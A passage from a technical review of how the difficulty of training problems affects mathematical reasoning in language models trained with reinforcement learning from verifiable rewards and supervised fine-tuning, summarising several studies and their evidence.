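where $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before fine-tuning and $\theta$ for those after it. If training has rearranged the model's internal features, this approximation should fail. For a public model that others had trained with GRPO on mathematics, the approximation's predictions were very close to the real ones, with a divergence of 0.06. For a model of the same size after SFT on a large set of reasoning examples, the divergence was 12.73. The two models had different amounts and kinds of training, so the numbers don't compare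 the methods on equal terms. But they suggest that RLVR mostly adjusts how a model uses features it already has, much as Muennighoff and colleagues and Ye and colleagues suppose for SFT on small sets. A hard problem can then reward a general procedure only if the base model already comes close enough to that procedure to stumble on it in one of its attempts.

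## The view that easy problems are enough, or necessary

Hard problems are expensive to write and often hard to mark, so it would be convenient if developers could do without them. Some researchers claim that a model trained only on easy problems does almost as well on hard tests as one trained on hard problems. Others claim that in reinforcement learning, a model can't learn to solve hard problems unless its training set also contains easy ones. Either claim could be true without the other.

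### Training on easy questions, testing on hard ones

The case for substituting easy data for hard data goes back to Hase, Bansal and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They studied how to train a model for questions so hard that people often label them wrongly. They used four sets of questions: ARC (school science from grades 3 to 8), the high-school and college science and mathematics questions from MMLU (a large multiple-choice test), StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts), and GSM8K.

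They used seven measures to separate easy questions from hard ones: grade level, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how poorly smaller models did on the question. On GSM8K, for example, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, but models did worse on the hard questions whichever measure was used, with one minor exception.

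Hase and colleagues then tested a model on hard questions only, after giving it easy examples, hard examples or none. They summarised the result in one number:

$$\text{Supervision Gap Recovered}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}.$$

If a model scores 50% without examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples provide 80% of the gain that the hard ones do. For Llama-2-70B, the study's main model, this share was between 70% and 100% on every measure in the main comparison.

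Some of these estimates are much more precise than others. The estimate is 96% ± 10 points for ARC sorted by grade level, 97% ± 59 for the college questions, 79% ± 60 for GSM8K, and 72% ± 93 for StrategyQA, an interval that includes both zero and complete recovery. Some intervals are wide because hard questions are scarce and because dividing by the difference between having examples and having none magnifies the noise when that difference is small.

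The training also used few examples. In the main results, Hase and colleagues put eight or ten examples in the prompt and didn't change the model's parameters. When they changed parameters, they used 160 examples. Ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones. They also checked whether the examples merely showed the model how to format an answer. Trivial questions in the same format worked less well than the best real examples in three of four comparisons, so the content of the examples had some effect.

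Very easy examples helped less. The model recovered 74% of the gap on college questions when the prompt contained 8th-grade science questions, but 57% when it contained 3rd-grade questions. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the model had already seen some of the test questions.

If easy questions are nearly as useful for training as hard ones and cost less to label, they can give better results for the same money. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, and found that spending a fixed budget on easy questions more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard test questions than spending it on hard ones. Easy questions also gave better results on the college test when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

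None of this contradicts Pei and colleagues, who found a gap of more than 20 points between training on difficult problems and training on simple ones. Their model learned to write long chains of thought from hundreds of thousands of solutions. Prompting a model with a few short examples can't show whether easy problems would teach that.

### Graders that learn from easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, ran a larger test with competition mathematics. They fine-tuned the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematical language model, on either easy problems only (levels 1 to 3 of MATH) or all five levels. With training solutions written by ChatGPT, the smaller version scored 30.0% on MATH500 when trained on easy problems only and 31.4% when trained on all levels. The larger one scored 32.2% and 35.4%. With a set of lower-quality solutions,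 the gaps were under one point. Sun and colleagues suspect that poor solutions teach only the format of an answer, in which case the difficulty of the problems would hardly matter.

MATH500 contains easy problems too, and a separate comparison for the 7-billion-parameter model splits the score by level. The model trained on all levels solved 51.7% of the easy test problems and 13.7% of the hard ones, while the model trained on levels 1 to 3 solved 44.1% and 14.9%. Leaving out the hard training problems therefore didn't lower the score on the hard test problems, where the easy-trained model was ahead by about three problems out of 260. It did worse only on the easy ones, perhaps because it had fewer training problems overall. But neither model solved many hard problems, so this is weak evidence that easy data teaches what is needed to solve them.

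Sun and colleagues were more interested in reward models, which grade solutions instead of writing them. They trained a reward model to judge each step of a solution, again using only problems from levels 1 to 3. For each test problem, they sampled many solutions, weighted each one based on its grade, and chose the answer with the highest total weight. This weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on hard problems than on easy ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the ability to grade solutions carries over from easy to hard problems better than the ability to write them.

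The same happened with programming. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with its single most likely program. When a grader trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs, the figure rose to 10.7%.

A grader can only choose among the solutions a model produces, so Sun and colleagues also used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% on MATH500, one point above the best earlier result for a model of this kind, which came from a model trained on problems from all levels. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, again a difference of about three problems.

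Later work found narrower transfer. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that the benefit shrinks as training and test problems grow further apart in difficulty, whether the training problems are easier or harder than the test problems. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy instances of a task improved performance on harder instances with every method except plain SFT. However, the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different form. A skill that transfers to problems with extra steps but not to a different form is only partly abstract under the definition of abstract reasoning used here.

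### A task with two chains

The claim that easy problems are necessary has a mathematical proof behind it, though for a very simple model. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a task about following arrows. Take ten numbered points and arrange them in two chains of five:

- 7 → 2 → 9 → 4 → 1
- 3 → 10 → 5 → 8 → 6

The model receives the eight arrows in a jumbled order, followed by a starting point, such as point 2. It has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. For point 2, the correct end is point 1. The model writes one point after another and stops as soon as it writes point 1 or point 6. The reward is 1 if it stops at the correct end and 0 otherwise, whatever it wrote before that.

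Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers can always solve this task in one step if the chains can be arbitrarily long. With intermediate steps, a single layer is enough. The obvious method is to follow the arrows from 2 to 9 to 4 to 1. But Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a model can also earn nearly full reward by moving back and forth along the correct chain until it happens to reach the end. Because both methods earn about the same reward, it isn't obvious in advance which one training will produce.

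A problem is easy if it starts near the end of a chain. Starting from 4 takes one step and starting from 7 takes four. To describe a whole training set, Ran-Milo and colleagues define its *simplicity mass*. If the chains have $n$ points and $Q(i)$ is the probability that a problem starts at the $i$-th point, then the $s$-simplicity mass is

$$\sum_{i=n-s}^{n-1} Q(i),$$

the share of problems that start at most $s$ steps from the end. If all four possible starting positions in the example are equally common, the 1-simplicity mass is 0.25 and the 2-simplicity mass is 0.5.

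The model in the proof starts with a little competence: it is somewhat more likely to step forward along an arrow than backward, and has at least some fixed probability of switching to the other chain. Training then follows the exact average effect of the reward, in continuous time.

**With easy problems.** Suppose the $s$-simplicity mass is $c>0$ for some fixed $s$. Then after a training time of order

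$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2},$$

every step the model takes is a forward step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds from any starting point, including ones much further from the end than any in training. The theorem has an extra condition, that the simplicity mass at distance $\lceil an\rceil$ is also exactly $c$, for some fraction $a$ between 0 and 1. In other words, there must be no problems of intermediate difficulty. With chains of 100 points, $s=3$, $a=0.5$ and $c=0.2$, a fifth of the problems would start within three steps of the end and the rest more than 50 steps away. Ran-Milo and colleagues think that only their method of proof requires this gap, and their experiments worked without it.

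**Without easy problems.** Suppose instead that the simplicity mass at distance $\lceil an\rceil$ is zero, so that every problem requires more than a fixed fraction of the chain. Then for all training times

$$t<\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $n$, the probability of any given kind of output differs by less than $\varepsilon$ from what it was before training. The model has learned essentially nothing, and the wait grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

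The guarantee for easy problems applies to single steps, and small errors add up over a long walk. To make the whole walk reliable, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$. This raises the training time from order $n^2$ to order $n^4$, which is still far less than exponential.

### Why a long random walk teaches nothing

The proof turns on what happens when the untrained model jumps to a distant point. It may land on either chain, and from then on it is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the probability of at least one such jump, and $\bar S$ is the probability of finishing at the right end without any, the overall chance of success is

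$$S=(1-h)\,\bar S+\tfrac12 h.$$

To get a feel for the numbers, suppose that the model jumps with probability 20% at each step and otherwise always moves forward.

| Steps to the end | Attempts without a jump | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 75.6% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 55.4% |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 50.0007% |

From three steps away, following the arrows visibly affects the reward. From 50 steps away, only about one attempt in 70,000 gets there by following them. A coin toss decides the outcome of all the others, so the lucky attempts contain the same mixture of good and bad steps as the unlucky ones. Training makes the steps in lucky attempts more likely and the steps in unlucky attempts less likely, so the changes almost cancel. In the theorem, the remainder is exponentially small. It would be hard to detect in a real training run, which has a limited sample of attempts and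 far larger random noise.

This obstacle differs from the one Pikus and colleagues describe, in which all attempts at a problem get the same reward. Here the model is right half the time, so by their formula nearly every step would count as learnable, but the mixed rewards contain no information about how to solve the problem. A moderate pass rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the model learns anything from a problem, especially if the answer is easy to guess.

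Easy problems help because the model applies the same rule at every point, finding the arrow that starts there and following it to the next point. On short walks, this rule earns reward often enough for training to strengthen it, which then helps the model on longer walks too. In one simulation with chains of 12 points, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained the model only on problems that took at most four steps. It then solved every test problem by following the arrows, including those that took 11 steps.

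### Language models and chains of equations

Ran-Milo and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model with 3 billion parameters. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations such as $x_3=(x_4+1) \bmod 2$, in which every variable is 0 or 1 and depends on at most two others. The model had to find the value of one variable. A problem's complexity, which could be up to 15, was the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to that variable. The researchers trained copies of the model on different mixtures of problems for 800 steps with GRPO, rewarding the correct answer and the right format, and tested each copy on 1,000 problems of complexity 15. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

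| Complexity of training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Every answer is 0 or 1, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The models trained only on the hardest problems learned almost nothing about solving them, even though their training problems matched the test exactly. The models trained on complexity 1 to 10 solved almost all the test problems, which were longer than any they had trained on.

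The mixed sets were also more varied than the hard one, which might explain the difference. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore compared two training sets that each had three levels of complexity, with the same share of problems at level 15 and the same amount of training. Qwen scored 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, and 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15. The number of levels can't explain this gap, since it was the same in both sets. But the comparison can't separate the effect of easy problems from the effect of a wider range of difficulty, because adding easy problems to a set with a fixed top level always widens the range.

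In a second setting, they used a small model with 100 million parameters that had already learned from worked solutions to arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations. The test problems had 20 operations, and the scores are pass@128. Training only on 20-operation problems gave 43.15%, compared with 84.77% for 10 to 20 operations and 78.68% for 10 to 17. A comparison of two training sets with four difficulty levels each had the same outcome as before, with levels 10, 13, 17 and 20 giving 80.20% and levels 17 to 20 giving 48.22%. The "easy" problems here had ten operations, the most the model had seen in its earlier training. As with the easy equations, the model could already make some progress on them.

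Accuracy alone doesn't show which method a model used, so Ran-Milo and colleagues also audited the solutions. They used equations that formed a single chain, for which the efficient procedure is to trace the dependencies back from the target to a known value and then calculate forward. GPT-5.1 judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions did this. The audit adds to the evidence, from the high accuracy on unseen lengths, that the model had a general procedure. Showing that training produced this procedure would require the same count for the base model, which may have favoured the procedure from the start but made too many mistakes carrying it out.

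### How far the result reaches

The theorems cover one task and a one-layer model whose attention (the mechanism that selects which parts of the input to use) is linear. Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed several of the theorems' assumptions in simulations and saw the same behaviour, but still used only one-layer models.

This model's behaviour depends on three numbers: how strongly it attends to the arrow leaving the current point, to the arrow entering it, and to all the others. It therefore cannot represent a rule that works three steps from the end and fails at 30. In a sense, generalisation from short walks to long ones is built in. A language model, with billions of parameters, could easily learn a trick that solves only short problems, like the template that adds up every number in the problem to find an average.

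Ran-Milo and colleagues note that a language model they trained only on very simple problems also failed on the hardest test, although simple problems alone had been enough for the one-layer model. So for language models, it is safer to include easy problems in the training set than to train on them alone, but this leaves open how easy they should be.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied that question with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a different path-finding task. Several branches extend from a central point, and the model has to give the path from that point to the tip of a named branch. With ten branches of ten points each, the base model never succeeded, so plain reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. Three other, more elaborate methods also failed. Two give credit for individual steps and the third encourages at least one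 success among several attempts, but all three depend on some attempts succeeding.

Mixing in an equal number of medium-sized problems, with five branches of five points, solved the difficulty. The model reached about 85% on the large problems with the same reinforcement-learning method. A model trained only on the medium-sized problems reached about 65% on the large ones, a strong result for easier data alone.

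Problems that were even easier didn't help, and the model's written steps suggest why. When the easy problems had two branches of five points, the model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, even on problems with ten branches. When they had five branches of two points, it looked up the tip in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it solved the easy half of its training set and none of the hard half. Each habit is a solution template that earned full reward on the easy problems. The experiment's main finding is that easier problems are needed, but this result is direct evidence for the worry that easy problems teach patterns.

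It may be hard to tell in advance which problems are too easy. Prakash and Buvanesh got around this by mixing all four kinds of problem in equal shares. The model learned the large ones, and the problems that had taught bad habits did no lasting harm once problems of a suitable size were included.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory of why a good spread matters. Their model has to apply a series of operations in the right order. It can already perform each operation, so it only has to learn which one comes next. They train it on a mixture of lengths, each $R$ times the one before, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32 for $R=2$. When $R$ is moderate, the model starts to improve at each length before it has finished learning the previous one, so it progresses steadily to longer problems. When $R$ is very large, it masters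 one length and then makes no visible progress on the next for a long time, until its accuracy suddenly rises.

Huang and colleagues calculate how much time the smaller gaps save. If $d$ is the number of possible states in the task and $C$ is the shortest length in the mixture, the total training time falls by a factor of at least about

$$d^{\,C^2/(C+R)}.$$

The exponent grows as $R$ shrinks, so a finer ladder gives a larger guaranteed saving. A language model trained to multiply numbers of different lengths showed the same pattern. It progressed steadily when the lengths covered a smooth range, but when they were few and widely spaced, it stalled for long periods and sometimes never recovered.

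Their theory also limits the claim that easy problems are necessary. If training contains only problems beyond a critical length, reinforcement learning from final answers gets an exponentially weak signal, much as in the two-chain task. SFT on the same problems succeeds because the model gets a target for each step and doesn't have to discover the whole sequence before it gets any feedback. Easy problems and worked solutions are thus two ways to provide usable feedback. A developer may need neither if the base model already solves some of the hard problems by sound reasoning. This was probably true of the hardest tenth of GSM8K, which would explain how Pikus and colleagues got their largest gains without any easy problems.

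## The view that very hard problems teach shortcuts

A model can learn from a hard problem if it sometimes solves it by sound reasoning. But some problems are so hard that the model almost never does, though it occasionally gets the right answer by a flawed method. The checker rewards those attempts too, so on this view, training on such problems teaches the model the flawed methods.

### How many correct answers are lucky

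Suppose a model reasons soundly to the answer with probability $s$, and that its final answer is otherwise right by luck 5% of the time. The share of correct answers that rest on sound reasoning is then

$$\frac{s}{s+0.05(1-s)}.$$

| Chance of sound reasoning ($s$) | Pass rate | Sound share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 81.0% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 52.5% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 14.5% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 9.8% | 51% |
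| 0.01 | 6.0% | 17% |

When $s=0.01$, five out of six rewards go to answers that are correct by luck. About a third of groups of eight attempts contain a lucky answer, while fewer than 8% contain one reached by sound reasoning. GRPO also gives such rare successes a large weight.

The 5% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. A random guess at an AIME answer is right one time in a thousand. At that rate, 91% of correct answers would be sound even at $s=0.01$. On yes-or-no questions, where a random guess is right half the time, only 2% of correct answers would be sound at the same $s$.

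Lucky answers also don't automatically teach a bad method, because most guesses earn no reward. At $s=0.01$, the average reward is 0.0595. A sound attempt earns 0.94 more than that, while a guess earns 0.0095 less on average. With enough samples, training would therefore favour sound reasoning even though most of the rewards go to guesses. Real training runs use few attempts per problem, so noise can easily hide the small gap between guesses and the average.

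Repeatable shortcuts are a bigger problem than lucky guesses because training can reward them every time. If a model can write "40" with no working and always be right, it receives as much reward as it would for a perfect derivation, and more than it would for a derivation with occasional slips. Supporting the view therefore requires evidence that rewarded attempts at very hard problems are often flawed and that training carries those flaws over to other problems.

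### Problems that resist training

Chen, He and Zhao (2026) provide evidence in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that the rewarded attempts are flawed. They trained three small models with GRPO and classed a problem as hard if its pass rate before training was below 10%. They called a hard problem "learnable" if its pass rate was above 10% after training, and "unlearnable" if it was still below 10% even though at least one attempt had earned a reward during training. They repeated each training run three times and kept only the problems that fell in the same group every time. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable and 14% to 32% were learnable. The models never produced a correct answer to most of the rest.

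To judge the reasoning, they had GPT-5-mini rate attempts with correct final answers from 0 to 5, using 100 problems from each group. Before training, attempts at unlearnable problems got lower ratings than attempts at learnable ones, and the gap widened during training. Reasoning on the learnable problems improved early, but it stayed poor on many of the unlearnable ones.

In one example, a boy earns $1 for his first hour of babysitting, $2 for the second and so on up to $6 for the sixth, and then the cycle starts again. In 39 hours he earns six cycles of $21 plus $6 for the last three hours, or $132. The model added up the first eight hours incorrectly, added $11 for each of two more hours to get $44, and multiplied by 3, which also gives $132. GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning 1 out of 5, but the checker would have given the answer full reward.

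The lucky-answer formula predicts some of this difference in quality. Problems with $s=0.05$ and $s=0.01$ would both count as hard, but 51% of correct answers to the first would be sound, compared with 17% for the second. The unlearnable problems may differ from the other hard ones only in being harder.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model just had too few correct attempts to learn from. They fixed every group at one correct and seven wrong attempts, reusing old successes when necessary. In other runs they relaxed the limits that GRPO places on changes to the model. Neither step closed the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. SFT on correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model also failed to close it. This is some evidence against the shortcut explanation, because those solutions were probably sounder than the small model's own.

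Chen and colleagues' own explanation relies on gradients. A problem's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. If two problems have similar gradients, training on one should help with the other. The gradients of unlearnable problems had little in common with those of other problems, even close variants. For example, if the original problem asks for the positive integer $x$ with $x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3)+1=379^2$, a variant might replace 379 with 991. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents unlearnable problems in a flawed way that reinforcement learning can't easily repair.

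### Unlearnable or slow

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with the smallest of the three models, which has half a billion parameters. They kept the published groups of problems and ran the training five times. In their main run, the average reward on the problems called unlearnable rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, roughly a third of the 0.112 rise on learnable problems. The reward on easy problems rose by 0.380.

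Separate tests before and after training showed a larger change. The pass rate on the 156 unlearnable problems rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in every run, which put the group's average above the 10% cutoff used to define it. The original labels are also based on limited samples, so sampling error can put a problem in the wrong group.

Chakma and colleagues found a flaw in the gradient comparison too. A problem's gradient is an average over its correct attempts, and hard problems have few of them. Out of 200 attempts, the median was 8 correct for unlearnable problems and 65 for easy ones. Averages over fewer attempts contain more noise, which makes them look less alike. Suppose that every attempt's gradient consists of the same shared part, of length 1, plus unrelated noise of length 4. The expected similarity between two problems, each averaged over $n$ attempts, is then about

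$$\frac{1}{1+16/n},$$

which is 0.33 for 8 attempts and 0.80 for 64. The problems would look very different even though the underlying direction is the same for all of them.

In the real data, gradients from easy problems were 2.33 times as similar to one another as those from unlearnable problems. The ratio fell to 1.54 when both groups had 11 correct attempts per problem. The matched comparison leaves out the hardest cases, because only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct attempts. Average similarity in this comparison was 0.139 for easy problems, 0.101 for learnable hard problems and 0.090 for unlearnable ones. An explanation of why some hard problems resist training has to account for the difference between the two hard groups, which is small.

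Chakma and colleagues couldn't check whether flawed reasoning caused the slow progress, because they hadn't saved the attempts from training. They also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, while the limit in the original study was 5,120.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether very hard problems are harmful. They removed the 404 of 1,023 training problems that at least one run had flagged as very hard, and trained five new copies of the model on the rest. If the flagged problems had been teaching harmful shortcuts, the new models should have done better. Their accuracy was 0.5 points lower on MATH500 and 0.1 points lower on 2,000 other problems, and both differences are within the noise. For this small model, including the hardest problems in an ordinary mixture caused no measurable harm and made little difference to accuracy.

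Longer training may increase the risk of shortcuts. Chen and colleagues mention that when they kept training, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while accuracy on the validation problems fell. One would expect this if the model had found repeatable shortcuts or memorised the answers.

### Training on one problem at a time

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* argues most directly that the damage spreads. The researchers sampled eight attempts at each problem in MATH. They classed a problem as easy if all eight were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They ran GRPO on each set separately. The table gives the average percentage score on five mathematics tests.

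| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.4 | 19.7 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |

Training on medium problems produced the best results for both Qwen models, while training on hard problems changed all three models' scores by no more than two points. The small change is equally consistent with hard problems teaching shortcuts and with their teaching almost nothing because most groups of attempts contain no correct one.

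To separate these possibilities, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem and then tested it on other problems. They did this separately for ten problems from each level. With only one problem in the training set, any change in the model must come from that problem.

| Training problem | Correct attempts at the start | Average score on five tests | Range on MATH500 |
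|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 31.1% | 64.0% |
| Easy | 70–88% | 35.1% | 65.0–68.6% |
| Medium | 59–81% | 35.5% | 64.6–72.0% |
| Hard | 0–43% | 32.6% | 48.0–71.4% |

The wide range of results for hard problems is the main evidence that they are risky, but the ten individual runs weaken that evidence. In three runs, the model never earned a reward and its test scores barely changed. A fourth run used a problem that was not very hard, since 43% of attempts were correct at the start, and it produced the highest average of all thirty runs. In the other six, the model began with 2% or less of attempts correct and later earned rewards. Three of these runs raised the MATH500 score and three lowered it. Each problem was used in only one run, so it is also unclear how much of the variation comes from the problem and how much from chance.

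The easy and medium problems had similar pass rates at the start, so these runs are weak evidence about which of the two levels is better.

One example does show a shortcut spreading to other problems. The problem was to find an angle in a figure with two parallel lines, and the model earned a reward by writing only the answer, 40. As training on this problem continued, the model's average response on other problems shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. The responses got shorter before the accuracy fell, so a developer could use response length as an early warning.

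The model did learn a shortcut here, but training it on a single problem made that unusually likely. Answering "40" at once always earned the reward. In ordinary training, the same habit would fail on thousands of other problems and lose reward.

Training on a single problem can also improve scores for reasons unrelated to that problem's mathematics. Every run that earned rewards gained at least five points on Minerva, including the run with the lowest MATH500 score. The three runs without rewards gained at most about two points. The models may have learned to present their answers in a form the checker accepts.

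Some problems look very hard only because the answer key is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the question asks how much he spends in total. Four of the daily pills cost $1.50 each and the other five cost $7 each, which makes $41 a day and $574 for the 14 days. The answer key gives 41, so a model that forgets to multiply by 14 gets full reward and one that solves the problem correctly gets none. Training on this problem does favour bad reasoning, but the remedy is to correct the key, however hard the problem is.

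### What the internal features add

The same study also looks for the effects of difficulty inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into 24,576 features. Researchers name each feature after the tokens on which it is most active or the tokens it makes more likely. This study's autoencoder is also trained to keep some features steady from one token to the next, because a step of reasoning usually spans several tokens.

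The researchers built the autoencoder from the activity of a model trained on the full dataset. They then applied it unchanged to the models trained on easy, medium and hard problems, so that they could compare the same features in all of them. To find features connected with reasoning, they gave each one a score, which in simplified notation is

$$a^{+}H^{\alpha}-a^{-}.$$

Here $a^{+}$ is the feature's share of all feature activity on a fixed list of reasoning words, and $a^{-}$ is its share on all other tokens. $H$ measures, from 0 to 1, how evenly the feature responds to different groups of words on the list, and $\alpha$ sets how much this evenness counts.

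In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, training on easy problems strengthened features that the researchers associate with direct calculation and short answers. Medium problems strengthened features for words that draw conclusions, check a proof or introduce a step in a derivation. Hard problems weakened many of these reasoning features and strengthened others tied to connective filler, letters that label points in geometry, and subscripts in formulas. The paper interprets this as a shift from transferable routines to narrow habits.

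Another count could support the opposite conclusion. The researchers also looked for features whose reasoning score rose strongly at only one level of difficulty, and found 35 for hard problems, 5 for easy ones and 4 for medium ones. By that measure, hard problems add the most new reasoning, and the paper calls them "mechanistically rich".

Much of the argument depends on the names the researchers give to features, and those names are open to dispute. In the model trained on all the data, one feature is active on the phrase that introduces the final answer. The researchers call it a routine for summarising answers, but it could equally be a formatting habit. Another is active on words such as "test", "using" and "start", which they take as a sign of active problem-solving. It is similarly hard to distinguish a word that draws a conclusion from one that merely fills a gap. Since the score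 depends on which words a feature accompanies, a model that learned to write "therefore" more often without reasoning any better could also get a higher score.

Changing a feature and watching what the model does would be a better test. The researchers came closer to this by using the reasoning features as an extra training signal. The features affected how strongly each token counted and provided a substitute reward when all eight attempts had the same result. The average score was 38.4%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on the full dataset. Two more correct answers on AIME 2024 account for 1.3 of the 1.7 points, so the gain is weak support for the labels.

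### Shortcuts in expert solutions

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't reward lucky guesses, but it can still teach a model to skip steps. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, argue that fine-tuning a model directly on human experts' solutions to hard problems damages its reasoning. Experts write for readers who can fill in the gaps, so a solution might state the roots of an equation without solving it, or use the fact that an angle is acute without proving it. A model that imitates these solutions learns to state results without working them out. Expert solutions also leave out false starts and corrections, which some models depend on.

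One remedy is to have the model rewrite the expert's solution more fully in its own style, though it may then force its derivation to fit the answer it was given. In one example, it drops the irrational part of an expression to reach that answer. Ordinary SFT then trains the model to imitate this invalid step along with the valid ones.

Mendes and colleagues discourage this with a different training objective. They compare the model in training, $M$, with two frozen copies of its original self. One copy, $T$, sees the expert's full solution. The other, $N$, sees only a list of the intermediate results, so it tends to jump from one to the next. At each token, training minimises

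$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,T)-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,N),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the second term. The model moves towards the copy that can follow the argument and away from the copy that has only the results.

One experiment used 417 past AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. Training on these problems with GRPO lowered the model's pass@k on harder tests, while the paper's own method raised it. Across the paper's experiments, each of which used fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, pass@128 rose by up to 31%. The same hard problems can therefore help or hurt a model, depending on how it learns from them.

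This evidence is more about how solutions are written than how hard the problems are, since a terse solution to an easy problem also has gaps. By contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues got large gains from long solutions to hard problems, even though nearly half of the solutions were wrong. Missing steps may do more harm than mistakes, at least when the aim is to teach a model to reason at length.

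### Breaking hard problems up

If very hard problems produce too few sound attempts, a developer could make the problems easier. The feature study tried this by reversing its hard problems. Each new version gives the original answer, hides one of the numbers in the question and asks for that number. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.9% after training on these versions, compared with 31.9% after training on the originals. The higher figure was close to the result of training on the full dataset.

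Chen and colleagues had less success with subproblems. They asked GPT-5 to split each unlearnable problem into smaller parts whose answers would lead directly to the solution, and they trained on the parts and the originals together. The model learned the parts even faster than it had learned the learnable problems, but it still made little progress on the originals. Learning the parts apparently wasn't enough for a small model to combine them.

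In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They chose 98 problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts without running out of space for its answer. Using a correct solution from a stronger model, they wrote one simpler subproblem for each problem and put it in the prompt with its worked solution. A second model checked that the added text didn't give away the original problem's answer. With this help, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%.

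The model would have solved some of these problems in eight more attempts without any help. On a different set of about 1,250 problems that it had failed eight times, it solved 9.5% when given eight more attempts. That is far below 78 out of 98, so luck explains only a small part of the result. Putting an unrelated worked example in the prompt would have been a useful further control, because it would have shown how much the result depends on the content of the hint.

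The hints didn't change the model's parameters. For training, Lu and colleagues used a longer procedure.

1. A strong model splits a hard problem into two or three easier ones, then splits those again, up to three levels deep. The researchers keep a split only if seeing the solved parts helps at least one weaker model with the larger problem.
2. The strong model writes harder variants of the smallest parts.
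3. It combines these variants, level by level, into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
4. The researchers keep the new problem if gpt-oss-120b solves it in one to seven of eight attempts and at least one correct attempt finishes within the length limit.

With a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, GRPO on these new problems raised the model's average on eight mathematics tests from 61.2% to 69.8%. Training on existing problems of suitable difficulty raised it to 67.0%, so much of the gain came from having problems at the right level. Much of it also came from learning to finish within the limit, since at 32,000 tokens the new problems raised the average only from 75.9% to 77.4%. On 47 especially hard competition problems, however, the gain at the longer limit was still large, from 16.2% to 27.1%.

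After this training, the model solved 25.0% of the roughly 1,250 problems it had originally failed, given eight attempts at each. The untrained model solved 9.5% on its second try. A model trained on simpler versions of the hard problems, which a strong model had rewritten without splitting them up, solved nearly as many, 23.2%.

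## The view that the best difficulty depends on data size and model strength

Whether a problem is too hard to be useful may depend on the model and on how many similar problems it trains on. Liu and colleagues use this idea to reconcile the studies that disagree about difficulty.

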